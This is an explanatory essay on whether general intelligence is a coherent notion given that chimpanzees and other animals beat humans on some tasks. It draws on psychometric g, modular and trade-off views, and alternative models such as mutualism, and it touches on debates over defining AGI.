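# Is general intelligence a coherent notion if chimpanzees and monkeys outperform humans on some tasks?

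## The question and three meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence is the supposed capacity that lets one mind cope with many kinds of problems. Psychologists have used it for more than a century to explain human test scores, biologists have looked for it in rodents and primates, and some AI companies say they aim to build an artificial version of it. Specialists have long asked whether the notion is coherent, and the question reached a wider public partly through a young chimpanzee named Ayumu. In 2007 Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that Ayumu had outscored nine university students at recalling the positions of numerals flashed on a screen for a fraction of a second. The report spread widely, and Collins recalls in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that he shared it in a 2012 blog post with the opposite title.

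Some writers have drawn a larger moral from animal victories. Kevin Kelly drew it from squirrels, which by his account can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) he concluded that intelligence is not a single dimension, and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no meaning. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

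1. Some animals beat humans at some cognitive tasks.
2. If intelligence were one general quantity, the more intelligent species would win at every task.
3. So intelligence is not one general quantity.

The conclusion follows if one adds that humans do better at many other tasks, which nobody disputes. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), a review that covers the numeral experiments, reports that chimpanzees did worse than humans at imitation and at cross-modal matching (recognising through one sense what another sense has taken in). Since each species does better at some tasks, the more intelligent one, whichever it is, does not do better at all of them. The dispute is therefore about the two premises.

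Step 1 is in doubt for the best-known case. Collins withdrew his claim because Ayumu had practised the task at length and the students had not practised at all. There is also some doubt about what counts as a cognitive task. Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, observe that pigeons find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but that we would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for it, any more than we would a person for learning to walk. They credit such feats to evolution, as a kind of intelligence that belongs to the species. Still, some version of step 1 is surely true. Bats interpret echoes better than people do, which is enough to establish step 1 if interpreting echoes is cognition.

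The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, the claim that a more intelligent species would win everywhere. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) discuss the property behind this claim, which they call transitivity: if one agent (a person, an animal or a program) is more capable than another, it solves everything the other one solves. They expect this to hold only where scores on different tasks correlate strongly, and they cite a video-game competition for AI systems in which different programs came out best on different games. Anyone who asserts step 2 without that condition is treating intelligence as a substance that determines every score by itself. In an interview carried by ThePrint, the psychologist Alison Gopnik described a similar picture, of a magical substance that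 people are born with in varying quantities, as a "folk idea" that is very prevalent among AI researchers. The animal victories count against the folk idea, but researchers use the term "general intelligence" for at least three other things, and the argument needs checking against each of them.

General intelligence can mean a statistical factor. Schoolchildren who do well at arithmetic also tend to do well at vocabulary, and a single number per child summarises this tendency. It can also mean breadth, as when the same person can read a lease, cook dinner and find the way through an unfamiliar town, while a chess program can only play chess. Or it can mean an all-purpose mechanism in the mind, such as the short-term memory that lets someone both carry a digit in a sum and remember the start of a long sentence until they reach its end.

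### A factor behind test scores

The statistical meaning rests on a finding called the positive manifold. When a large group of people takes a varied set of cognitive tests, scores on any two tests correlate positively, so people who do better than average on one tend to do better than average on the other. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in the early twentieth century, and Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, count it among the most replicated results in the psychology of individual differences. The invented scores below, each out of 20, illustrate this pattern.

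| | Vocabulary | Number series | Mental rotation | Digit recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 16 | 15 | 11 | 60 |
| Ben | 14 | 17 | 12 | 14 | 57 |
| Chloe | 13 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 50 |
| Dev | 10 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 44 |
| Eva | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 31 |

The four tests form six pairs, and all six correlations are positive. They range from about 0.19 (mental rotation with digit recall) to about 0.87 (vocabulary with mental rotation), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A positive manifold is a tendency that leaves plenty of room for exceptions. Ana has the highest total but comes fourth out of five at digit recall, two points behind Dev, who is second from the bottom overall.

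Psychologists summarise such correlations with a single factor called g. According to Burkart and colleagues, g typically accounts for around 40% of the variance in human test performance. Narrower groups of abilities and factors specific to each test account for the rest. So people with higher g often score lower on a given test than people with lower g, as psychologists who believe in g expect. Step 2 is therefore false of g even within one species.

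Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that g describes a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. Test designers leave out items that everybody or nobody solves, because these do not distinguish between people. An ability that all healthy adults share to the same degree therefore does not contribute to g. A contest between a chimpanzee and some students is a comparison across species, for which researchers use a different factor, G, computed from differences between species. One victory by Ayumu therefore has little bearing on g. A broad set of tests on which people's scores failed to correlate would undermine it.

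### Breadth of goals or tasks

Many researchers who work on animals or machines use "intelligence" to mean breadth of ability. The *NSF Workshop Report* (2025), on intelligent behaviour across animal species, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which matches the wording of a well-known definition from AI research. Step 2 fails again on this meaning, since an agent can manage many tasks without being the best at any of them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure generality and capability separately. They ask readers to imagine an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things but nothing hard, which would make it general but not very intelligent.

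The argument's conclusion may still be right. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that general intelligence exists, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but deny that it is one quantity. They argue that there are very many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to weight them all into a single score. So a person can accept step 3 in full and still speak of general intelligence. Showing that no intelligence is general takes a separate argument, and Kelly rightly lists the two claims separately in *The Technium*.

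### An all-purpose mechanism

According to Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, a mind has general intelligence if it can apply one central set of mental resources to many different tasks. Psychologists call such resources domain-general, and call those that serve only one sort of problem domain-specific. Burkart and colleagues give the example of animals that store food, which may have evolved a very strong spatial memory for retrieving it without becoming any better at other things. They also mention digging wasps, which measure a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. If a wasp is interrupted at any point in this routine, it has to start again from the beginning.

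Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it, is a leading candidate for a domain-general resource. Burkart and colleagues give an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and g in humans, and some psychologists have suggested that the two cannot be told apart.

The animal argument has some force against this meaning, but how much depends on the animal. A squirrel's memory for acorns looks domain-specific, so squirrels being better than us at finding acorns would not tell us whether people also have general-purpose mechanisms. A chimpanzee that beat people at working memory would be a harder case. If general intelligence came from working memory, an animal with more of it ought to do better across the board, and chimpanzees do not. Taking Ayumu's result at face value would therefore mean either that working memory is at most one part of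 what produces general intelligence, or that recalling flashed numerals draws on something other than what psychologists call working memory in humans. Inoue and Matsuzawa likened the performance to eidetic imagery, the retention of an accurate and detailed image of a scene, which is fairly common in children and declines with age. That comparison favours the view that the chimpanzee was using something more specialised than working memory, if the result holds up at all.

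The general factor, g, can arise without such a mechanism. Burkart and colleagues describe a model that van der Maas and others published in 2006, in which a child's cognitive processes start out independent and then strengthen one another as the child develops. Test scores end up correlating positively, so a psychologist would find a general factor even though no all-purpose mechanism produced it. A mind could also have both general and domain-specific mechanisms. Burkart and colleagues find domain-specific components throughout human cognition, and evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. An animal with both kinds of mechanism could use either to outperform another animal on a task, and we could not tell from the score alone which it had used.

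### Performance and ability

Performance is what an individual did on a particular test, while ability is the lasting capacity the tester wants to measure. They differ because a score also depends on practice, motivation, eyesight, and whether the subject has hands. Shevlin and colleagues give examples from animal research. The standard mirror test of self-recognition suits only species that see reasonably well. Tests of causal understanding often require tools, which a primate or an elephant can grasp but a fish must handle with its mouth. Species also differ in impulse control, so when an animal fails, the experimenter may not know whether it lacked the ability being tested or the self-control to show it.

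High scores can also be misleading. Shevlin and colleagues conclude that chess, long considered a summit of human intellect, does not require general intelligence, because programs that could do nothing else won at it. Language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a high score is, at best, correlated with a wider set of capacities in humans. Someone would have to establish that correlation separately for machines or apes. Similarly, even if Ayumu won fairly at numeral recall, this would not by itself show that he had more of whatever numeral recall indicates in a student.

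The same worry has changed how some AI researchers build tests. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) describes a move away from task-oriented tests, such as chess and Go, towards ability-oriented tests, which give a system new problems of a given kind.

### Why AI research inherited the question

AI researchers took the human mind as their model from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal that defined it, as Shevlin and colleagues recount, as a machine behaving "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with the breadth of ability that people credit to humans, though definitions differ. Some researchers have also applied the psychologists' general factor, g, to AI. *A Coherence-Based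 Measure of AGI* (2025) extends the leading model of human abilities, a hierarchy with g at its top, to artificial systems.

Evidence that humans are specialists is a problem for any definition of general intelligence that uses humans as the standard. *A critique of pure learning* (2019) describes what people call AGI as "not general at all", because it requires matching human capacities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes are not the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who as a species play it badly.

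One of their co-authors, Yann LeCun, had already argued publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the human brain is extremely general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that this is far from obvious, and that with finite time, memory and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because Hassabis is describing what the brain could learn in principle, while most of the reply concerns how wide a range of problems people actually master. Both could be right, since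 a brain able to learn anything in principle could still master very little in one lifetime.

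## The view that there are many abilities and no general one

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is part of a longer argument. Many writers hold that people and animals have a collection of separate abilities, and that "general intelligence" is at best a loose name for the collection. They give different reasons for this view, some much better than others.

### Minds without a ranking

In his 2017 essay, Kelly, a technology writer, lists eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. He argues that if intelligence were a single dimension, we should be able to rank them by it. Nobody has scientific evidence for any such ranking, yet zoologists find remarkable differences in how animals think. Kelly infers that these differences are in kind, not amount. On his account, a mind is a bundle of many modes of cognition, including deduction, spatial reasoning, and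 short-term and long-term memory, each with its own scale. A squirrel is far ahead of us at remembering acorns and far behind on other scales.

Kelly blames the habit of ranking species by intelligence on the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every species alive today has behind it the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. This is true but does little to show that intelligence can't be ranked, since a mouse and an elephant are equally evolved too and we can still rank them by weight. His example of the eight animals is a stronger argument.

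Kelly still holds that cognition has separate modes. In *three modes of cognition*, Kelly (2026) writes that language models reason from knowledge far better than humans, but lack a flawless grasp of the real world and do not learn.

### A mind made of specialised mechanisms

Kelly does not say what his modes consist of. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain features of the mind as adaptations to problems our ancestors faced, are more specific. They hold that the mind consists largely of domain-specific mechanisms, or modules. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the main proponents, compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife with a different blade for each job. They argued that natural selection would have favoured such a design. In their view, a method for choosing nutritious food does not help with recognising a face or catching a cheat, and a method general enough for all three would involve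 searching through too many possibilities to reach a decision.

Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and have to say which cards they must turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is the D and the card with a number other than 3, and most people get it wrong. Most people get it right when a rule with the same logic says that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and the cards show what four customers are drinking or how old they are. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, which the drinking rule engages and the letter rule does not. Other psychologists explain the difference by how people interpret rules about permission in general. A cheat detector also cannot explain how some people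 solve the abstract version.

Animals provide clearer cases. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, the philosopher Marta Halina describes an example that the psychologist Sara Shettleworth discusses. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, stores thousands of seeds for the winter and remembers very well where it put them. But it is no better than related species, and sometimes worse, at remembering colours or where other birds have stored food. This is better evidence than the squirrel's acorns because it compares several kinds of memory and shows that only one has improved.

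The digger wasp is a weaker example than its fame suggests. It supposedly restarts its nesting routine after every interruption, but Halina reports that the wasps eventually adapted in some repetitions of the experiment, and that repeating the routine may even be useful to them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to perform specific intellectual operations and do not have a flexible, all-purpose information processor. They add that working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it, but that there is no obvious reason to group this ability with solving verbal puzzles.

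How much children learn is a problem for a strictly modular view. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, accepts that evolution could in principle have built in each human skill separately, or restricted learning to particular domains, and that this may have happened in other species. Chickens hatch with elaborate but narrow abilities and mature quickly. Human children spend years learning about everything from physics to other people's minds, and Gopnik thinks this long period of learning helped make the whole set of human skills possible. Like those who hold the modular view, she rejects general intelligence, but for a different reason.

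### Abilities that trade off

Gopnik claims that a mind can have more of some kinds of intelligence only by having less of others. If she is right, no person, animal or machine could have the most of every kind at once. This is a stronger claim than that there are many kinds of intelligence, which would still allow one mind to excel at all of them, just as the same person can be a fine cook and a fine swimmer.

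Gopnik's main example comes from computer science, where researchers distinguish exploring (trying something unknown in order to learn) from exploiting (using what already works). A diner who goes back to a reliable restaurant gets a good meal but learns nothing. Gopnik also describes a choice between two levers, one that wins half the time and one whose odds are unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the unknown lever has a 40% chance of being one that always wins, and otherwise never wins. A player with one pull left should take the familiar lever, which gives her a 50% chance of winning instead of 40%. A player with ten pulls left should try the unknown one first. If it wins, she stays with it and wins all ten times. If it loses, she switches to the familiar lever and wins 4.5 times on average in the remaining nine pulls. Her expected total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7 wins, compared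 with 5 from the familiar lever alone. Exploring is better here because she has time to use what she learns, though it lowers her chance of winning on the first pull.

The same tension arises in the search for ideas. A thinker can make small changes to her current hypothesis and keep whatever improves it. This is quick, but she may end up with a hypothesis that is better than all the nearby alternatives and much worse than a distant one. She can instead jump among unlikely hypotheses and waste a lot of time. Gopnik explains in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* that she can't get the full benefit of both at once. Programmers often compromise by using simulated annealing, in which a program starts by searching almost at random and gradually narrows its search. Gopnik proposes that human life follows the same schedule, with childhood as the exploring phase.

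Gopnik has some experimental support for this. Many of her studies use a small box that lights up and plays music when certain objects touch it, and participants have to work out what makes it go. In *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she said that adults did better on problems with an obvious solution, while four-year-olds beat college undergraduates when the right hypothesis was unlikely. Children are also better than adults at remembering details irrelevant to the task, but worse at remembering relevant ones. In a 2025 lecture for the Santa Fe Institute, she added a third capacity, for caring and passing on culture, which she associates with old age and regards as in tension with the other two.

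Halina finds trade-offs in memory as well. A patient known as AJ could recall every day of her life going back decades, and described this as uncontrollable and exhausting. People with this condition have trouble attending to the present, while some people with very poor memories of their own lives seem to excel at abstract thinking. One explanation is that forgetting details helps a mind to generalise. A species that remembers more than another is not necessarily more intelligent, which Halina calls the "more is not better" problem.

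Kelly makes a similar point with the engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design. I think these are good arguments against a mind that is best at everything, but they leave open whether some minds are better than others at most things. A household on a fixed income can spend more on rent only by spending less on food, but a richer household usually spends more on both. If people differ in something that works like income, such as how fast they learn, their abilities could rise and fall together even though each person faces trade-offs. Comparing four-year-olds with undergraduates doesn't show whether the undergraduates who explore best are the worst at exploiting.

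### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues say that people call human intelligence general either because an ordinary educated adult can do many things or because a human can specialise in any given task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both claims are circular, since each defines generality by what humans do and then finds that humans have it. On their view, evolution made us good at what survival required. We find walking easy and chess hard, but engineers found it much easier to build machines that play chess than machines that walk.

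The Magnus Carlsen example is meant for people who think that humans can specialise in anything. Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, so he shows how far human adaptation to chess can go. Computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult, so chess at that level is not beyond feasible computation. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess and that we fail to notice because we compare Carlsen only with other humans. Many animals also do things that humans cannot do well. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, for example, but bats are far better at it.

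These examples show that humans are not the best at everything, but an intelligence can be general without being the best at everything. The program that beats Carlsen cannot hold a conversation or learn to cook. Humans almost certainly did not evolve to play chess, so their ability to learn it is some evidence of generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive the problems we cannot solve, which are nearly all the problems there are. For example, ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible rules for sorting those combinations into two groups, a number with 309 digits. No finite mind or machine could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules, and most of them are arbitrary lists that nobody would ever need. But if being general required mastering them, nothing would be general, and the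 word could not distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. They find this model in the common account of AI progress, which puts narrow systems at the bottom, human-level systems in the middle and superintelligence at the top. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" also depend on it, since intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a quantity. Their main objection is that any way of weighting different goals and environments to produce one score would be arbitrary.

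Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the linear scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in the mechanisms behind it. By this standard, dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and octopuses are more familiar than AI systems because, like us, they have to find food and mates. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. On the linear model, one such mistake would show that a system was nowhere near our level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistake to an optical illusion, which can fool people without leading anyone to conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

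At one point they doubt that general intelligence is "a robustly real phenomenon", but there they mean a single capacity underlying performance in many domains. They still accept general intelligence in the sense of breadth, which is a matter of degree and has a great many dimensions. On their view, every intelligent being has some of it but none has all of it, since even a person would achieve almost nothing in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They also accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. This is a large concession, because it means that we can sometimes say which of two minds is more general, even if we cannot say it of a person and a dolphin.

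### Intelligence as an umbrella term

Halina makes a more practical objection, that scientists too often divide animals into intelligent ones, which imagine, plan and reason about causes, and mechanical ones, which run on instinct and simple association. Instinct and association also produce flexible behaviour, in humans as much as in other animals, so ruling them out does not show that an animal is intelligent. Success at a task does not show this either. American arcades of the 1970s had chickens that played noughts and crosses against customers and hardly ever lost, and one beat the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The chicken pecked a switch when a light flashed, and a computer chose the move. Halina favours tests that examine an animal's errors and biases, because there are usually more ways to fail at a task than to succeed, so failures reveal more about how the animal was trying to solve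 the problem.

Halina also doubts that the properties people associate with intelligence occur together. In great-tailed grackles, a North American bird, flexibility did not correlate with problem-solving ability or with speed at solving problems. She therefore treats "intelligence" as an umbrella term, which researchers can use to pick out a broad class of phenomena but which is too vague for detailed work on particular capacities such as memory and learning. She would still keep the word as a rough guide. She borrows an example from the philosopher Colin Allen, in which people could usefully study samples of a soft yellow metal before anyone had a precise definition of gold.

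### Who denies what

Strict modularists deny that general intelligence exists, if it means an all-purpose mechanism. They don't have to deny that a mind can handle many kinds of task, because enough specialized mechanisms together can make it versatile. Kelly goes further and says that humans do not have general-purpose minds at all, but he is less sure about animals. He allows that all the species on his list might have the same "general intelligence", but objects that nobody has a way to measure it.

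Gopnik's argument puts her with Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny only that general intelligence is a single quantity, though she sounds like the firmest denier of all. When she speaks to AI researchers, she uses a slide to claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, but she goes on to reject the idea of one thing that some people have more of than others. In her 2020 paper, she credits children with "a general capacity for learning".

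Halina doubts the word "intelligence" but is content to speak of flexible behaviour across many domains, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general". They say humans have an incredible ability to adapt and specialise within the range of tasks that we evolved to address, and much of their objection is to calling an ability with that limit general.

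## The view that a common factor lies behind many abilities

Psychologists who defend general intelligence explain the positive manifold by supposing that the tests have a common factor, since separate abilities would not by themselves explain it. Their model of a test score shows how much this factor determines who does better.

### From Spearman to Carroll

Spearman proposed in 1904 that a test score depends on a general factor (g), which all tests share, and on something specific to the test. He thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers found this scheme too simple. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) explain in *What Is IQ?*. Psychologists therefore added group factors, such as verbal and visuospatial ability, which cover several tests each. The group factors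 also correlate with one another, so psychologists kept g as a higher-level factor.

In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data, which Burkart and colleagues credit for g's wide acceptance today. The standard model, named after Cattell, Horn and Carroll, places fluid and crystallised intelligence below g. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge, and crystallised intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge and skill. Fluid intelligence is so close to g that statistical methods can hardly separate them.

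Complex tasks tend to depend on g more than simple ones do. Repeating a list of digits backwards, for example, correlates more strongly with g than repeating it forwards. Burkart and colleagues add that g predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than specific abilities do on their own. But g could predict these outcomes without causing them, and psychologists still disagree about what g is.

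### The model of a single score

The simplest version of the model gives the score of one person on one test as a sum:

Xᵢⱼ = mⱼ + λⱼgᵢ + sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

- Xᵢⱼ is the score of person i on test j.
- mⱼ is the average score on test j.
- λⱼ is the loading of test j, the number of points that one extra unit of g adds to the score.
- gᵢ is person i's level of the general factor, where 0 is the average and 1 unit is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people vary).
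- sᵢⱼ is person i's specific ability on test j, which includes any group factor.
- eᵢⱼ is error, such as a lucky guess or a noise outside the window.

Suppose a test has an average score of 12 and a loading of 2 on g. Someone one unit above average in g has an expected score of 14. If her specific ability on this test is 3 points below average and she gains 1 point by luck, she scores 12.

If test scores have a standard deviation of 1, the share of a test's variance due to g is the square of its loading on g. That share is typically about 40% in humans, so a typical loading is about 0.63. Two tests with this loading and nothing in common except g would correlate at 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40. A single factor can therefore produce a positive manifold, in which all the tests correlate positively with one another.

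The same figures imply that, on a test with the typical loading, someone whose g is one standard deviation below another person's will get the higher score about 28% of the time. This assumes that everything else affecting their scores varies independently and follows a bell curve.

### Why human correlations reveal nothing about chimpanzees

A correlation depends on how far individuals are from the average of their own group. In the table of invented scores in the first section, the five pupils got 18, 14, 13, 10 and 8 for vocabulary. Their average was 12.6, and their vocabulary scores correlated with mental rotation at 0.87. Suppose a second class had the same mental rotation scores but 7 points fewer each for vocabulary (11, 7, 6, 3 and 1). The average would fall to 5.6, but the best pupil would still be 5.4 points above it and the worst 4.6 points below it, so the correlation would still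 be 0.87.

The same is true if every pupil in the second class loses 7 points on one test and gains 3 on another. The six correlations stay the same, so a psychologist would calculate the same general factor from them. This also holds if the second class is another species. Chimpanzees could score far below or far above people on every test without changing any correlation among people. A psychologist could therefore know everything about g in humans without knowing which species scores higher or by how much.

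The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa made this mistake when he presented g as a mechanism that all humans have and that evolved to deal with new situations. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, object that the evidence for g concerns only differences between individuals. Kanazawa replied that all humans walk on two legs yet differ in how fast they run, and that g could likewise measure a universal adaptation. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues discuss this analogy in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated*. But nobody could learn from a table of running times that the runners had two legs, and humans would still be bipeds if they all ran at the same speed.

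### How a species with less g can win

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that g can be compared across species and that humans have more of it. Suppose also that a task has the same average term and the same loading for humans and chimpanzees, and that enough trials have been run for luck to even out. Subtracting the human score from the chimpanzee score leaves:

chimpanzee's lead = chimpanzee's advantage in specific ability − loading × gap in g

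So the chimpanzee scores higher on a task whenever its advantage in the specific ability is greater than the task's loading on g times the human lead in g. In the invented figures below, humans are 4 units ahead in g.

| Task | Loading | Human advantage from g | Chimpanzee's specific advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 points | 5 points | Human wins by 7 |
| B | 2 | 8 points | 10 points | Chimpanzee wins by 2 |
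| C | 0.5 | 2 points | 5 points | Chimpanzee wins by 3 |

The chimpanzee has the same specific advantage on tasks A and C, but it wins only on C, where g matters little. It can also win where g matters more, as on task B, if its specific advantage is large enough. Practice can have the same effect. The model has no separate term for practice, and thousands of trials on one task would mostly raise the specific part of the score.

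An animal victory therefore refutes only a model with no specific abilities, in which g determines every score apart from luck. Even Spearman's original theory included specific abilities. But including them makes the model hard to test with a single contest, since a large enough specific ability can explain any result. A human victory on one task is thus no better evidence for a human lead in g than a defeat is against it. Evidence of a gap in g has to come from the pattern across many tasks. If g were responsible for the whole gap between two species, the gap on each task would be proportional to the task's loading. If humans were 4 units ahead in g, for example, they would lead by 4 points on a task with a loading of 1 and by 12 on a task with a loading of 3.

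### When a test measures the same thing in two species

Any such comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Two individuals with the same g should then get the same score on average, whichever group they come from. An English vocabulary test given to pupils in London and Paris would fail this condition. The test could work reasonably well within each city, since pupils in Paris who knew more English words might well have higher g than their classmates, but a Parisian would score much lower than a Londoner with the same g.

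A test can fail in two main ways. First, the average term can differ between species. If humans can follow spoken instructions and apes can't, humans with average g might score 12 points and apes with the same g only 5, which would look like a large gap in intelligence. Second, the loading can differ. If humans solve a puzzle by reasoning and apes solve it through a habit built up over many trials, the puzzle might have a loading of 2 in humans and 0 in apes, and an ape's score would carry no information about its g.

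A specific advantage shared by a whole species also breaks invariance, because its members then score higher than members of other species with the same g. So the tasks on which an animal is most likely to beat humans are among the worst for comparing the two species on g, even though the animal does perform better on them.

Some statisticians argue that groups can be compared without full invariance, but researchers then have to choose how to define the comparison, and their choice can affect the answer. With animals, a more basic difficulty is that performance can differ from ability. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative psychometrics*, take inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive response, as their test case and ask whether the tasks researchers use to measure it in animals correlate.

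### A general factor without a general ability

Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of g, regarded it as a "source of variance in performance", which makes it a cause of high and low scores. Others have tried to identify this cause with processing speed, working memory, brain size or the brain's capacity to change. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports ample evidence that these matter to intelligence, but also that none is generally accepted as the single cause of g. Burgoyne et al. (2022) call g by itself a statistical description of the positive manifold, and say that a psychological explanation would have to identify the underlying processes. At least three theories do this without supposing that one ability lies behind all the tests.

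The oldest alternative explanation comes from Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that a general factor (g) can appear even when no single ability is responsible for the correlations between tests (Troche et al., 2021). He proposed that the mind has many small, independent processes and that each test samples some of them. Suppose there are 100 processes, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of those the test uses. Two tests that each use 50 processes at random will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Two tests that each use 20 will share about 4 and correlate at about 0.2. Almost any two tests will overlap, so the correlations are positive even though there may be no process that every test uses. On this theory, g summarizes the overlap, and a person with high g has many processes that work well.

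Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to sampling theory. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should sample few processes. Second, searching a picture and searching one's memory correlate strongly despite seeming unrelated, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Third, brain damage can impair one ability and spare others, whereas damage to widely shared processes should impair many. Van der Maas and colleagues find these facts hard to reconcile with Thomson's theory. They prefer the model mentioned in the first section, which they call mutualism, in which a child's cognitive processes strengthen one another.

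They compare the mind to a lake. Someone who measured water quality, plants and fish in many lakes might find that lakes that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. The parts of an ecosystem affect one another, which could explain this pattern without a hidden "lake energy". Cognitive processes may also affect one another. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which let her use her memory more efficiently.

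Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 cognitive processes each. Every process grew quickly at first and then levelled off at a limit that depended on its own biological resources. The limits averaged 3 and varied independently, so a simulated person with a high limit for one process was no more likely to have a high limit for another. When the processes did not affect each other, their final levels were uncorrelated. When every process gave every other a little help, growth stopped at:

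final level = own limit + 0.05 × sum of the final levels of the other 15 processes

The average final level was then 12 instead of 3, since 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. The formula also implies that someone whose memory limit is one unit higher will end up about 1.1 units higher in memory and about 0.2 units higher in each of the other processes. The final levels correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted them well. Van der Maas and colleagues got almost the same result from a simulation in which the processes did not help each other but had correlated limits, as they would if they shared a common cause. So a psychologist with only the adult scores could not tell which of the two mechanisms had produced them.

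The same model supports the suggestion in the previous section that abilities could rise and fall together despite trade-offs. Becoming an expert at chess takes time away from other pursuits, so van der Maas and colleagues let some processes in the model hold others back. Abilities still correlated positively with one another when nearly a fifth of the influences between processes were harmful.

Under mutualism, g is also a summary. Two people may have equal g for different reasons, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of a gift for language. The simulations prove only that mutual help could produce g, but some evidence from child development fits the theory. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and at 18. Mutualism can explain this because a process's starting level and speed of growth don't affect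 its final level in the model.

Kovacs and Conway return to Thomson's idea of overlap, but say which processes overlap most. In their process overlap theory, these are the executive processes, which keep attention on a goal and protect it from distraction. In a word span test, people remember a list of words, while in a reading span test they read a series of sentences and remember the last word of each, which demands more control of attention. Tests like reading span, which measure working memory, predict intelligence better than tests of simple storage like word span.

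The theory also replaces Thomson's sum, in which a strong process can make up for a weak one, with a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of what she is doing on half the questions won't score much above half marks, even if she has a large vocabulary or a talent for mental rotation. Poor attention therefore lowers scores on many tests, while the results of people with good attention depend more on the particular skills each test requires. This would explain why test scores correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability, and why a person's worst performances predict g better than her best ones.

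Kovacs and Conway think that there are several executive processes and that no single one has to take part in every test. They therefore stress that g is not the same thing as a central executive. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, likewise deny that g reflects a general cognitive ability. The theory predicted that the link between low ability and higher correlations would be stronger for working memory than for short-term memory, and a study by Kovacs, Conway and a colleague supported this. Its weak point is the executive processes, which Kovacs and Conway admit they have defined only in broad terms. Some measures of inhibition and of switching between tasks are only weakly related to reasoning.

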